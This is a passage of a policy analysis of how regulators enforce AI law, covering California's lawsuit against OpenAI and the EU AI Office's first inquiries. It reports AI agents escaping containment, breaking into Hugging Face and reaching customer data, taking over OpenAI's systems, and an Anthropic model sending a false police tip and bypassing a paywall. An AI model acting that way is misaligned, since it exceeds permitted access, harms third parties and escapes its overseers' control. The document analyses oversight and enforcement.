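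Reluctance to confront OpenAI is the least convincing explanation for Bonta's choice of law. If he had wanted to go easy on the company, he could have brought a narrow SB 53 case with a small maximum penalty. Instead he asked for the company's profits and for court orders over its research. Reluctance is a more plausible explanation for his silence about GPT-5.3-Codex, but the evidence doesn't show whether he was reluctant or the case was weak.

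### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 before it passed, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. Its proposal would require developers to monitor these models for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections at every stage of development.

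The definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, where agents broke in and reached customers' data, but not an attack that only knocked a public website offline. It also seems to exclude the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems, since no third party was involved. The proposed cybersecurity protections might still help prevent such a takeover. A broader definition would require developers to monitor for any serious loss of control, whoever owned the computers.

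OpenAI had its own reasons to ask for a new duty, which would also apply to its rivals and would not punish OpenAI for what had already happened. The request came about ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year, so lawmakers had little time to act on it. Even so, the request weakens the argument that stricter state rules on testing would make the United States lose its lead in AI. The year before, OpenAI's Chris Lehane had invoked the Space Race to warn California's governor about inconsistent state rules. After the attack, the company decided that it could accept a tighter state rule on unreleased models.

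### Whether the suit singles out OpenAI

OpenAI complains that the state seems to have singled it out over a problem that all the leading developers recognise. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

He has a point about the industry, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, also under the Unfair Competition Law, and cited incidents at more than one company. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and another bypassed a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's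 vote counts.

If only one company has to slow its testing, its less careful rivals gain an advantage. This is the race argument applied to companies instead of countries, and it is a good reason to prefer a rule that covers everyone but a weaker reason to drop the case. An office with few specialists has to choose which case to bring first, and the attack on Hugging Face was unusually large. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and obstructing an investigation, which are not problems that every AI lab shares.

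Bonta has not ruled out other cases. On the day he served the subpoena, he said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). If he never acts against another developer, OpenAI's complaint will look stronger.

### Other states, including Republican ones

Florida sued OpenAI before California did. On 1 June 2026, its Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a case against the company and Sam Altman personally, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. The suit has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Uthmeier said that Altman and ChatGPT had "chosen the AI race over the safety and security of kids" (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). In the complaint, his office blames the harm on a "quest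 to win the AI arms race".

President Trump uses the AI race as a reason to leave AI companies alone. Uthmeier, an official from his own party, uses it to explain why OpenAI was careless. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development before safety. Talk of a race can therefore help a plaintiff, because a company that says it has to move fast provides evidence of a motive for neglecting safety.

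The attack on Hugging Face led attorneys general from more states to demand an explanation from OpenAI. Their coalition included Pennsylvania's Dave Sunday, a Republican, who said that innovation "cannot come at the expense of public safety" (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All except Arizona have Republican attorneys general. The states make claims about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children, and cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence of rogue agents. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

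The eight states filed separately but shared lawyers and large passages of text, which lowered C, the cost of bringing a case, for each of them. They could also borrow arguments from earlier cases against social media companies, including one that ended in a large settlement with Meta in August.

These cases are good evidence that Republican attorneys general are willing to sue an AI company even though the president wants light regulation. But they are a weak test of competitiveness pressure. Frontier AI developers employ few people in Nebraska or West Virginia, so suing OpenAI puts little local business at risk. Most of the claims also concern identifiable victims, including children, whom voters of both parties want to protect. California had much more to lose, and its lawsuit is about how a company tests its models.

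### Staff and expertise

The attorney general's office needs technical staff to judge whether a company's testing was reasonable. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The website The Criterion AI reports that the legislature was considering a bill requiring the office to set up a programme to build AI expertise, and that Bonta was going ahead without waiting for it.

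These hiring plans are limited evidence against the theory that the threat of preemption stops states from investing in enforcement. A plan to hire people does not guarantee that they will be hired, and such staff would be useful in privacy and consumer cases even if Congress overrode SB 53.

The complaint against OpenAI lists eight of the office's lawyers in addition to Bonta. They face one of the world's most valuable private companies, which holds most of the evidence. The case could easily occupy the specialists the office would need to investigate a developer's safety framework. A lack of resources may therefore explain inaction on SB 53 better in 2027 than it did in February 2026.

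### Why this case was easier to bring

Bonta was under pressure to be strict as well as lenient. In 2025 he had allowed OpenAI to restructure in return for safety commitments and a promise to stay in California. Critics thought he had been too trusting. In 2026 the coalition EyesOnOpenAI urged him to revisit the agreement before the company went public, and one of the coalition's members accused OpenAI of "blatant disregard for its nonprofit status", according to the Economic Security Project. After an attack by hundreds of OpenAI's agents, doing nothing would have made these critics look right. R, the political damage he would suffer by suing, may therefore have been negative.

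The timing of the election doesn't show whether politics drove the decision. Bonta announced the investigation and the subpoena before the vote on 3 November, when they could help his campaign. But he filed the lawsuit, the step most likely to provoke a backlash, after he had won. If he had seen the lawsuit purely as a way to win votes, he would have had a reason to file it in October.

Altman's promise not to threaten to leave may have helped too, and the attack removed several of the usual obstacles to enforcement. The public already knew about it, the victim had described it, and OpenAI had published its own account, so the state didn't need a whistleblower to find out that something had gone wrong. The EU also opened its own inquiry into the attack.

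The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex had none of these advantages, although it is closer to what SB 53 was written for. The law is supposed to make companies keep their safety promises before anyone gets hurt, and an enforcer who waits for an incident gives up much of that benefit. In the law's first year, Bonta showed that he would sue California's best-known AI company while the president warned states against slowing the industry down, but he sued after a public disaster and did not need SB 53 to do so.

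His lawsuit could still strengthen the promises in safety frameworks. If the court finds that OpenAI deceived the public when it described its tests as strictly controlled, every developer will have to consider whether its own published assurances are true. A company that breaks its framework might then face a claim for deceptive practices, which carries much broader remedies than SB 53. If OpenAI wins, companies may conclude that general statements about safety carry little legal risk, and enforcers will have a greater need for precise promises they can check.

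## The EU's AI Office between simplification, American trade threats and its first cases

The EU's AI Office both enforces the EU's rules on AI models and promotes European AI. In the autumn of 2026 it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers. It was also organising a Brussels summit on the use of AI to close the four-week "European AI Innovation Month" announced by the European Commission.

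### An enforcer with a second job

The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists the Office's tasks, which include investigating possible breaches by model providers and encouraging AI businesses "to enhance the EU's competitiveness and economic growth". Two of the Office's six units, for regulation and for AI safety, do most of the supervision. The other four work on research, innovation policy, health and socially useful applications. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, is responsible for both kinds of work.

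Under its have-regard duty, Britain's FSA only had to consider London's competitive position, whereas the AI Office has staff and programmes meant to make Europe more competitive. But none of the Office's listed tasks requires the officials investigating a company to weigh a breach against the European economy, and other units do most of the promotion.

British law ranked the FSA's aims, with competitiveness below the four objectives. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) lists the Act's purposes as improving the EU's internal market, promoting trustworthy AI, protecting people from harm and supporting innovation. The Act doesn't rank these purposes, so when they conflict, managers can favour results they can count, the bias that Biber described. But a combined office also has an advantage, because people who follow AI research closely are more likely to understand the models they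 regulate.

The Commission also combines the two roles at the top. The AI Office prepares a case, but the 27 commissioners normally decide on large fines collectively. Some of the people who would have to deal with the political harm from a fine on an American company (R in the enforcement model) therefore help decide whether to impose it, including the trade commissioner, who negotiates with Washington. By contrast, a British minister could praise light-touch regulation in a speech but had no vote on the FSA's cases.

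The usual competitiveness argument is weaker in Brussels than in California, because Europe has fewer leading AI developers to lose. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes the EU as a distant third in AI behind the United States and China. A strict case against OpenAI might help a European rival such as Mistral. But European businesses would suffer if American developers released their models later in Europe or not at all, and the US government can retaliate against European exporters that have nothing to do with AI.

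### A small unit with a large job

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cited a Commission official who counted 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team, out of 145 in the whole Office. Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). The figures of 36, 38 and more than 40 appear to describe the same unit, and the differences are too small to matter.

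McNeil wrote that the EU was adding another 38 people to the AI Office as enforcement began. Soares found that the Commission had only proposed these posts, which still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

Even with the extra posts, the unit would be small. Lawfare cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Hiring them would be hard because the Office's job advertisements offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn millions.

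The Commission makes up for some of this with outside help. The Irish Times (2026) reported that it had hired specialists, including the evaluation group METR, to help its regulators spot signs that models might escape human oversight. In June 2026, the Commission also appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which can alert the Office to systemic risks.

The AI Office's small staff makes each case harder to bring, but it isn't good evidence that competitiveness pressure has weakened the Office. AI companies would outbid a public employer for specialists whatever politicians thought about the race with China, and the Commission has asked for more posts.

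### From the Draghi report to the AI omnibus

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States largely because it had missed the growth of digital technology. Most of his remedies concerned investment, but he also blamed regulation. The report counted around 100 EU technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. It criticised the AI Act for placing extra requirements on models above a computing power threshold that some leading models had already passed.

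In 2025 the Commission made simplification, which meant cutting and delaying obligations on business, one of its main policies. It announced in February that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause.

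Draghi asked for less than the companies did. In a speech that September, he said the Act's first rules had caused no major complications and called for pausing only the high-risk rules. Two months later, the Commission proposed a package of amendments, known as the AI omnibus, that would delay those rules. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on the package on 7 May 2026.

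The new dates below are those given by 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
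| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers over those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

So the companies obtained a delay of 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems but none for general-purpose models. The Commission could investigate and fine model providers from 2 August 2026, the date set in the original Act (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

The delay had reasons other than competitiveness. The technical standards that would tell companies how to meet the high-risk rules were late, so starting the rules on time would have exposed companies to penalties before those standards were finished. Many governments were late too. Marcelin notes that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act covered only eight of the 27 member states, although the deadline had passed the previous August.

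The omnibus also added some rules. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit material of people without their consent.

### Changing the law is different from declining to enforce it

A company that sells a hiring system in early 2027 without meeting the high-risk rules won't break the law, because those rules won't yet apply. A regulator who leaves that company alone isn't showing reluctance to enforce the law. The EU's legislators postponed the rules in public, the delay benefits every company in the same position, and voters can find out who supported it.

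If the Commission instead dropped a case against OpenAI because it feared American tariffs, OpenAI's legal duties would not change. Only that company would benefit, and outsiders might never learn that officials had found a breach. A lack of high-risk cases in 2026 is no guide to regulators' willingness to enforce the law, but a lack of cases against model providers could be, though only for the period since 2 August.

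The omnibus may still affect how the AI Office treats model providers. Lawfare points out that the Commission proposed giving the Office sole supervision of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. Unless the Office's staff grows to match, this extra work leaves less time for each investigation of a model. Officials might also infer from the cuts to obligations that their superiors would not welcome a fight with a large company, though no public document shows that they have. The Commission also did not delay its powers over model providers, although it had the opportunity and industry had asked it to.

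### American threats and European fines

The best evidence about trade pressure comes from two older EU laws: the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and transparency on online platforms, and competition law, which bars dominant companies from abusing their power. In 2025, the Commission fined an American company under each of them during a trade dispute.

The Commission planned to fine Google on 1 September 2025 for favouring its own services in online advertising technology, but postponed the announcement at the last moment. Reuters and other outlets, citing unnamed sources, reported that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had objected. The EU was waiting for the United States to cut its tariff on European cars, as the two sides had agreed that summer. On 5 September, before the lower tariff had taken effect, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion. President Trump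 threatened an investigation under Section 301, an American law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign trade practices.

The press reports are good evidence that a trade official can delay a fine inside the Commission, although they rely on anonymous sources. The delay they describe lasted four days. It is conjecture that American pressure also reduced the fine or softened the Commission's demands on Google.

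The case against X, Elon Musk's social network, took much longer. The Commission opened it in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, including that X's paid blue check marks misled users. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, again citing unnamed officials, that the Commission was holding back its decision during trade talks with Washington. The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, almost 17 months after the preliminary findings.

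Trade talks probably account for part of that delay, but nobody outside the Commission can say how much. This was the first fine under the Digital Services Act, and a regulator has good reason to be careful with a decision the company is likely to challenge in court. The fine drew suspicion because it was far below the legal maximum of 6% of turnover. But it covered deceptive design and transparency, and the Commission was still investigating more serious allegations about illegal content.

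The US response went beyond tariffs. In mid-December the US Trade Representative named several European companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions if the EU continued to act against American technology companies. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner responsible for the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The other four worked for groups that campaign against online hatred and disinformation.

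Unlike a tariff, which hurts exporters, a visa ban hurts the official personally. It could make someone at the AI Office more reluctant to put their name to a decision, especially if they hope to work in the United States later. It is not known whether this has happened.

The Commission still fined Google again in July 2026, despite looming new American tariffs. The €890 million fine was for breaching the Digital Markets Act, which sets competition rules for the largest platforms (Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026)). The EU's competition chief called it the bloc's "duty to defend rule of law" (The Irish Times' *EU fines Google €890m in test of Donald Trump's threats* (2026)). Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. He threatened substantial tariffs and another Section 301 investigation (Gulf News' *Trump says EU to pay 'very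 big price' for Google fine*). The US Trade Representative said the fine had made the transatlantic trade deal less certain (Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026)).

These three fines show that American threats haven't stopped the EU from enforcing its digital laws, but the threats may still have an effect. Lawfare calculates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion, so the July fine was less than 0.3% of turnover. A small fine may reflect a minor breach, caution about the law or fear of retaliation, and we can't tell which from the amount alone.

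A rough calculation shows why commissioners might take even an unlikely threat seriously. The EU sells about €500 billion of goods a year to the United States, so an extra tariff of one percentage point would add about €5 billion a year in duties, shared between European exporters and American buyers. If a fine created a 10% chance of such a tariff, the expected duties would be €500 million a year. That is close to €600 million, the maximum AI Act fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover.

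Dropping a fine because of a threat also gives Washington more reason to threaten again. A public threat may therefore make a commissioner who cares about the EU's authority over its own market more willing to fine a company, because backing down would be visible.

The AI Office is in a different position from the officials who fined Google and X. Lawfare notes that the Digital Services Act team was larger and had years of experience with competition cases. The rules on AI models are also new and vague, so political pressure could stop a case more easily. But American officials would find it awkward to object to questions about the attack on Hugging Face, for which California is also suing OpenAI.

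### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* is consistent with that date. It reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

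News reports disagree about how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Euractiv, which interviewed Virkkunen, reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies about copyright and some developers of the most advanced models about security. In October a Reuters report, carried by Dunya News as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), said the requests to more than 30 companies concerned safety and security, with copyright questions following later.

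Euractiv's version is more likely to be right, because Mätzler also describes a general request with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Most likely, more than 30 companies received some kind of request, and a smaller group, which the Commission has not named, had to answer questions about severe risks. The Reuters report also mentions fines of up to 7% of turnover, but that ceiling applies to banned uses of AI. For model providers it is 3%.

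Virkkunen told Euractiv that the security questions were mainly about how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries.

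The Commission did not send requests to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some of them. Chinese start-ups were among the recipients, according to Dunya News. This weakens the complaint that Europe's rules give Chinese developers an advantage over American ones, although the Commission may find it harder to get useful answers from companies in China.

### Why a "simple" request is a mild step

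Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a simple request is the milder of two ways to demand documents. The Commission can punish a company for a misleading answer, but must adopt a formal decision before punishing one that doesn't answer. Euractiv describes a similar sequence under the AI Act. If a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not answering.

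In the enforcement model, a request takes few of the Office's resources and carries little political risk, because it doesn't accuse the company of a breach, delay a product or give officials access to a model. It can still be useful, since a company that answers falsely risks a penalty. Proving that a company lied about how many agents escaped is much easier than proving that its safeguards were inadequate, which may take years of argument between experts.

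The Commission has several stronger powers, and it had announced no use of them by early December 2026.

| Step | What it involves | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | Informal talks about how a provider manages risk | Under way since August 2025 |
| Request for information | Written questions and demands for documents | First sent on 24 August 2026 |
| Further request | A fine if the provider still doesn't answer | None announced |
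| Evaluation | Officials or outside experts test the model and can ask for its source code | None announced |
| Corrective measures | Safeguards, binding commitments, or restriction or recall of the model | None announced |
| Fine for a breach | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

The Office can evaluate a model if the information it receives is insufficient, or if the scientific panel formally warns it about a systemic risk.

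### OpenAI, Anthropic and the exemption for testing

On 14 October 2026 Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three other organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

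The Commission confirmed the requests on 25 November. It asked both companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether any of these cases affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel had contributed questions since a special meeting on 9 October, so at least some of the questions came after the August round.

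The Commission calls these steps its "first enforcement actions". It has not announced any finding that either company broke the law, so "investigation" here means that officials are gathering facts.

Lawyers quoted by Constantin doubt that the AI Act covers what happened, because it exempts research and testing. The exemption, in Article 2, also covers development, but it applies only before a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI could argue that its agents escaped during such testing. If a court agreed, the Commission would have no case, even if the test had been careless.

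One of the Commission's several possible answers is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in "real world conditions", and agents that attack another company over the internet are operating in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as something a company does on purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data, and OpenAI would reply that it had meant to keep the agents in a closed environment.

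A better argument relies on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. The reference to development would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire life. The two articles are hard to reconcile, though, and only the EU's courts can settle which one prevails.

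The answer may also differ between models. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models in the attack was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI would find it harder to claim an exemption that ends when a model reaches the market. The Commission would still have to show a systemic risk to the EU, which may be why it asked whether the incidents had affected Europe.

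Euractiv had also reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. That notification would make it more awkward for OpenAI to argue that the Act has nothing to do with the attack. It doesn't settle the legal question, though, since a cautious company may report an incident that it believes the law doesn't cover.

If the Commission never fines either company, the reason may be this dispute rather than political pressure. California's officials found that the same attack fell outside SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, so they sued under older laws instead. The AI Office has no general consumer protection law that it could use in the same way. If its lawyers conclude that the testing exemption applies, the chance of winning, q, falls close to zero and American threats make no difference.

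### Whether the Office is moving too slowly

Some critics wanted the Office to act sooner after the attack on Hugging Face. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called Europe's response "silence", according to Soares. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act as one of its members, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post, according to 高. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

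When OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, the Office could only ask for information, because its power to compel answers did not begin until 2 August. The complaints are therefore fairer as criticism of how the EU learns about incidents than of its willingness to enforce the law.

Just before that date, researchers and campaign groups asked the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate its few staff on the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident. The Office partly followed this advice. It sent its first requests within a month and asked the most advanced developers additional questions, but its best-known inquiry is about incidents that had already happened.

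The European Commission defends a gradual approach in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which calls compliance dialogues a "first tool of choice" and says officials may use their formal powers where dialogue is not enough. A good argument for this approach is that an engineer who explains a problem in a private meeting may help to get it fixed within days, while a company that expects a fine will send its lawyers. Mätzler, who dealt with the Office on behalf of providers, found its approach before August "very cooperative" and thinks it now expects more of them.

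Outsiders can't check the results of dialogue between the Commission and providers. Virkkunen said some providers had received no request because the Commission already had close contact with them. Such a provider may have satisfied the Office, or it may have persuaded officials to accept less than the law requires. Publishing a short account of what each provider had agreed to change would help people tell which had happened, without revealing trade secrets.

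The political climate has also become more favourable to strict enforcement. In September 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the EU would bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them slow the pace of development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address*). This makes it harder to argue that the AI Office's superiors want it to hold back on enforcement for the sake of an AI race. But she offered the companies cooperation, which is easier to support than a fine that could start another trade dispute.

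Four months without a fine is too short to show that the AI Office is unwilling to impose one. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its case against X about four months after the largest platforms' duties began, and it took another two years to impose a fine. If the AI Office moved at the same speed, its first fine would come in December 2028. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably be several generations past the models that escaped in 2026.

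## Arrangements that protect the willingness to enforce

Governments have tried several ways to keep outside pressure from determining what a regulator does. Each protects against only some forms of competitiveness pressure. A guaranteed budget, for example, doesn't prevent a threat to repeal the law. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear power, aviation, offshore drilling and banking, because AI law is new and has few of these protections.

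| Arrangement | What it protects against | Position in AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regulator and promoter | A duty to help the industry | Attorneys general don't run AI promotion; the European Commission does |
| Secure funding and terms of office | Budget cuts and dismissal | Governors can't dismiss attorneys general, but legislatures set their budgets |
| Several enforcers | Pressure on any one of them | One enforcer per jurisdiction, but large developers answer to several jurisdictions |
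| Independent audits | High costs and missing evidence | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Fixed triggers | Pressure not to investigate | No state law obliges the attorney general to investigate |
| Whistleblower channels | Dependence on the company for information | California and Illinois, but not New York's RAISE Act |
| Private lawsuits | An enforcer's refusal to sue | New York and Illinois bar them; California has no express bar |
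| Published reasons | Pressure to drop a case quietly | No state law requires them |

### Separating regulation from promotion

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage nuclear power and regulate its safety. It tried to protect the public without requirements so strict that they "would inhibit the growth of the industry", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*. In October 1974 President Ford signed a law that split the commission in two, according to an official history (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy took over development.

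The NRC (2014) credits the split with "ensuring credible oversight", but this is a regulator's opinion of itself. Congress also had another motive, since a Senate committee wanted to bring the government's scattered energy research together. The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission, and the new law could not immediately change their assumptions.

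The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a similar double role from 1958, according to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed 110 people, and critics blamed the double role. Congress made safety the FAA's highest priority that autumn and deleted some of the promotional wording.

The change was smaller than people often think. The U.S. Congress wrote in its conference report that it did not intend "any changes in the FAA's current organization or functions" and wanted only to address "public perceptions" of a conflict. The final text kept a duty to encourage "the development of civil aeronautics" and added a duty to encourage safety.

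A single agency, the Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and regulated the safety of offshore drilling. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 people. E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* reports that official reviews then called for a safety regulator separate from lease sales. By the end of 2011 the Interior Department had divided the agency into separate offices for leasing, safety and revenue.

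This separation lasted about 15 years. On 10 July 2026 the Interior Secretary signed an order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, that put leasing and safety back together. The department argues that the two bureaus duplicated each other's managers and computer systems, and that the safety rules written after the disaster remain in force. It also argues that the root causes of the disaster were mainly failures by companies, not the way the old agency was organised. This argument is weaker, because a safety regulator exists to catch companies' failures. The department kept the revenue office separate to avoid conflicts of interest, so it accepts the principle of separation for revenue.

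Two senior Democrats asked Congress's audit agency to examine whether the merger would weaken oversight (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). It is too early to know whether it will. But the history shows that one minister can undo a separation that another ordered, whereas the NRC, which Congress created by statute, has lasted more than 50 years.

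For AI, the European Commission is the obvious place to separate supervision from promotion. It could move the AI Office's two supervisory units into a body with no promotional work. This would remove one source of conflict, but the commissioners would still vote on large fines. The new body might also lose touch with the researchers who understand the models best.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, two decades after Congress made safety the agency's first priority. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused new flight control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

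The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote in 2020, attributes the FAA's weak oversight to "regulatory capture". FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on several safety questions, including lightning protection on the 787. The FAA also let Boeing leave a modern crew alerting system off the 737 MAX, partly because of the cost. Boeing was under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, and the MAX programme's leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room.

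In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents disagreed that the agency made "data-driven decisions about safety regardless of external pressure". FlightGlobal reports that staff described companies appealing to senior managers or to Congress when an inspector stood in their way. Only a quarter of the 7,100 staff responded, and they did so soon after the crashes, so unhappy employees may be overrepresented. Even so, their account shows how pressure can survive a change in the law, since a company can go to an inspector's superiors whether or not the agency has a legal duty to promote the industry.

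The 737 MAX is an imperfect test of separating safety regulation from industry promotion, because Congress had left part of the FAA's promotional duty in place. Apart from that duty, the FAA also relied on Boeing because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone else. An AI regulator with a few dozen specialists will depend on developers in the same way, whatever its mandate.

### Secure funding and protected terms of office

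A fixed term protects an official from dismissal over an unpopular case, and a guaranteed income protects the office from a punitive budget cut. In the enforcement model, both reduce R, the political penalty for acting.

The FAA had some of this protection. Its head serves a fixed five-year term, and the 1996 law gave the agency more independence from the Department of Transportation and let it charge some new fees. The agency still deferred to Boeing. A fixed term protects the agency's head, but in the MAX case it was often managers who overruled their own experts.

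Britain's FSA was funded by fees from the firms it regulated and still supervised them lightly. An AI regulator that depended on fees from half a dozen developers could also face a budget shortfall if it lost one of them. A legislature could avoid this by fixing the regulator's total income in law and dividing the bill among the remaining developers.

Insulation also weakens democratic control. Officials whom nobody can dismiss or defund might pursue their own idea of acceptable risk, and voters who thought them too strict could do little about it. The best answer is to treat policy and individual cases differently. A legislature can change the law or publish new priorities, and voters can judge it for that, but no politician should be able to have a case against a particular company dropped. States that elect their attorneys general take a different approach, which gives voters direct control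 but also gives the enforcer a reason to prefer popular cases.

### Several enforcers with overlapping powers

If several enforcers can act on the same breach, a company or government that wants to prevent a case has to discourage all of them. Suppose three enforcers each have a 10% chance of bringing a case and decide independently. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

But enforcers rarely decide independently. A credible threat of federal preemption would discourage California, New York and Illinois at the same time, so the combined chance might stay close to 10%. Each office might also leave an expensive case to the others. The EU adds more protection than a fourth state would because Congress can't override European law, although the EU faces trade threats of its own.

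When federal and state examiners took turns examining American banks, the federal examiners downgraded banks that the state examiners had rated generously. This is good evidence that a second supervisor helps. Overlap is harmful, though, if a company can choose which regulator it answers to, as American banks can by changing their charters. The second enforcer therefore needs authority that the company cannot opt out of.

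Illinois requires developers to report serious incidents to both the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Neither office can therefore keep a report from the other, whereas California's emergency agency can keep one from the Attorney General.

Companies object that several enforcers could punish them twice for one mistake, but the state fines are too small for that to matter much. Conflicting interpretations would be a bigger problem, because one enforcer might accept a safeguard that another had ruled inadequate. Courts could deduct earlier fines from later ones, and enforcers could agree that one of them will lead each case.

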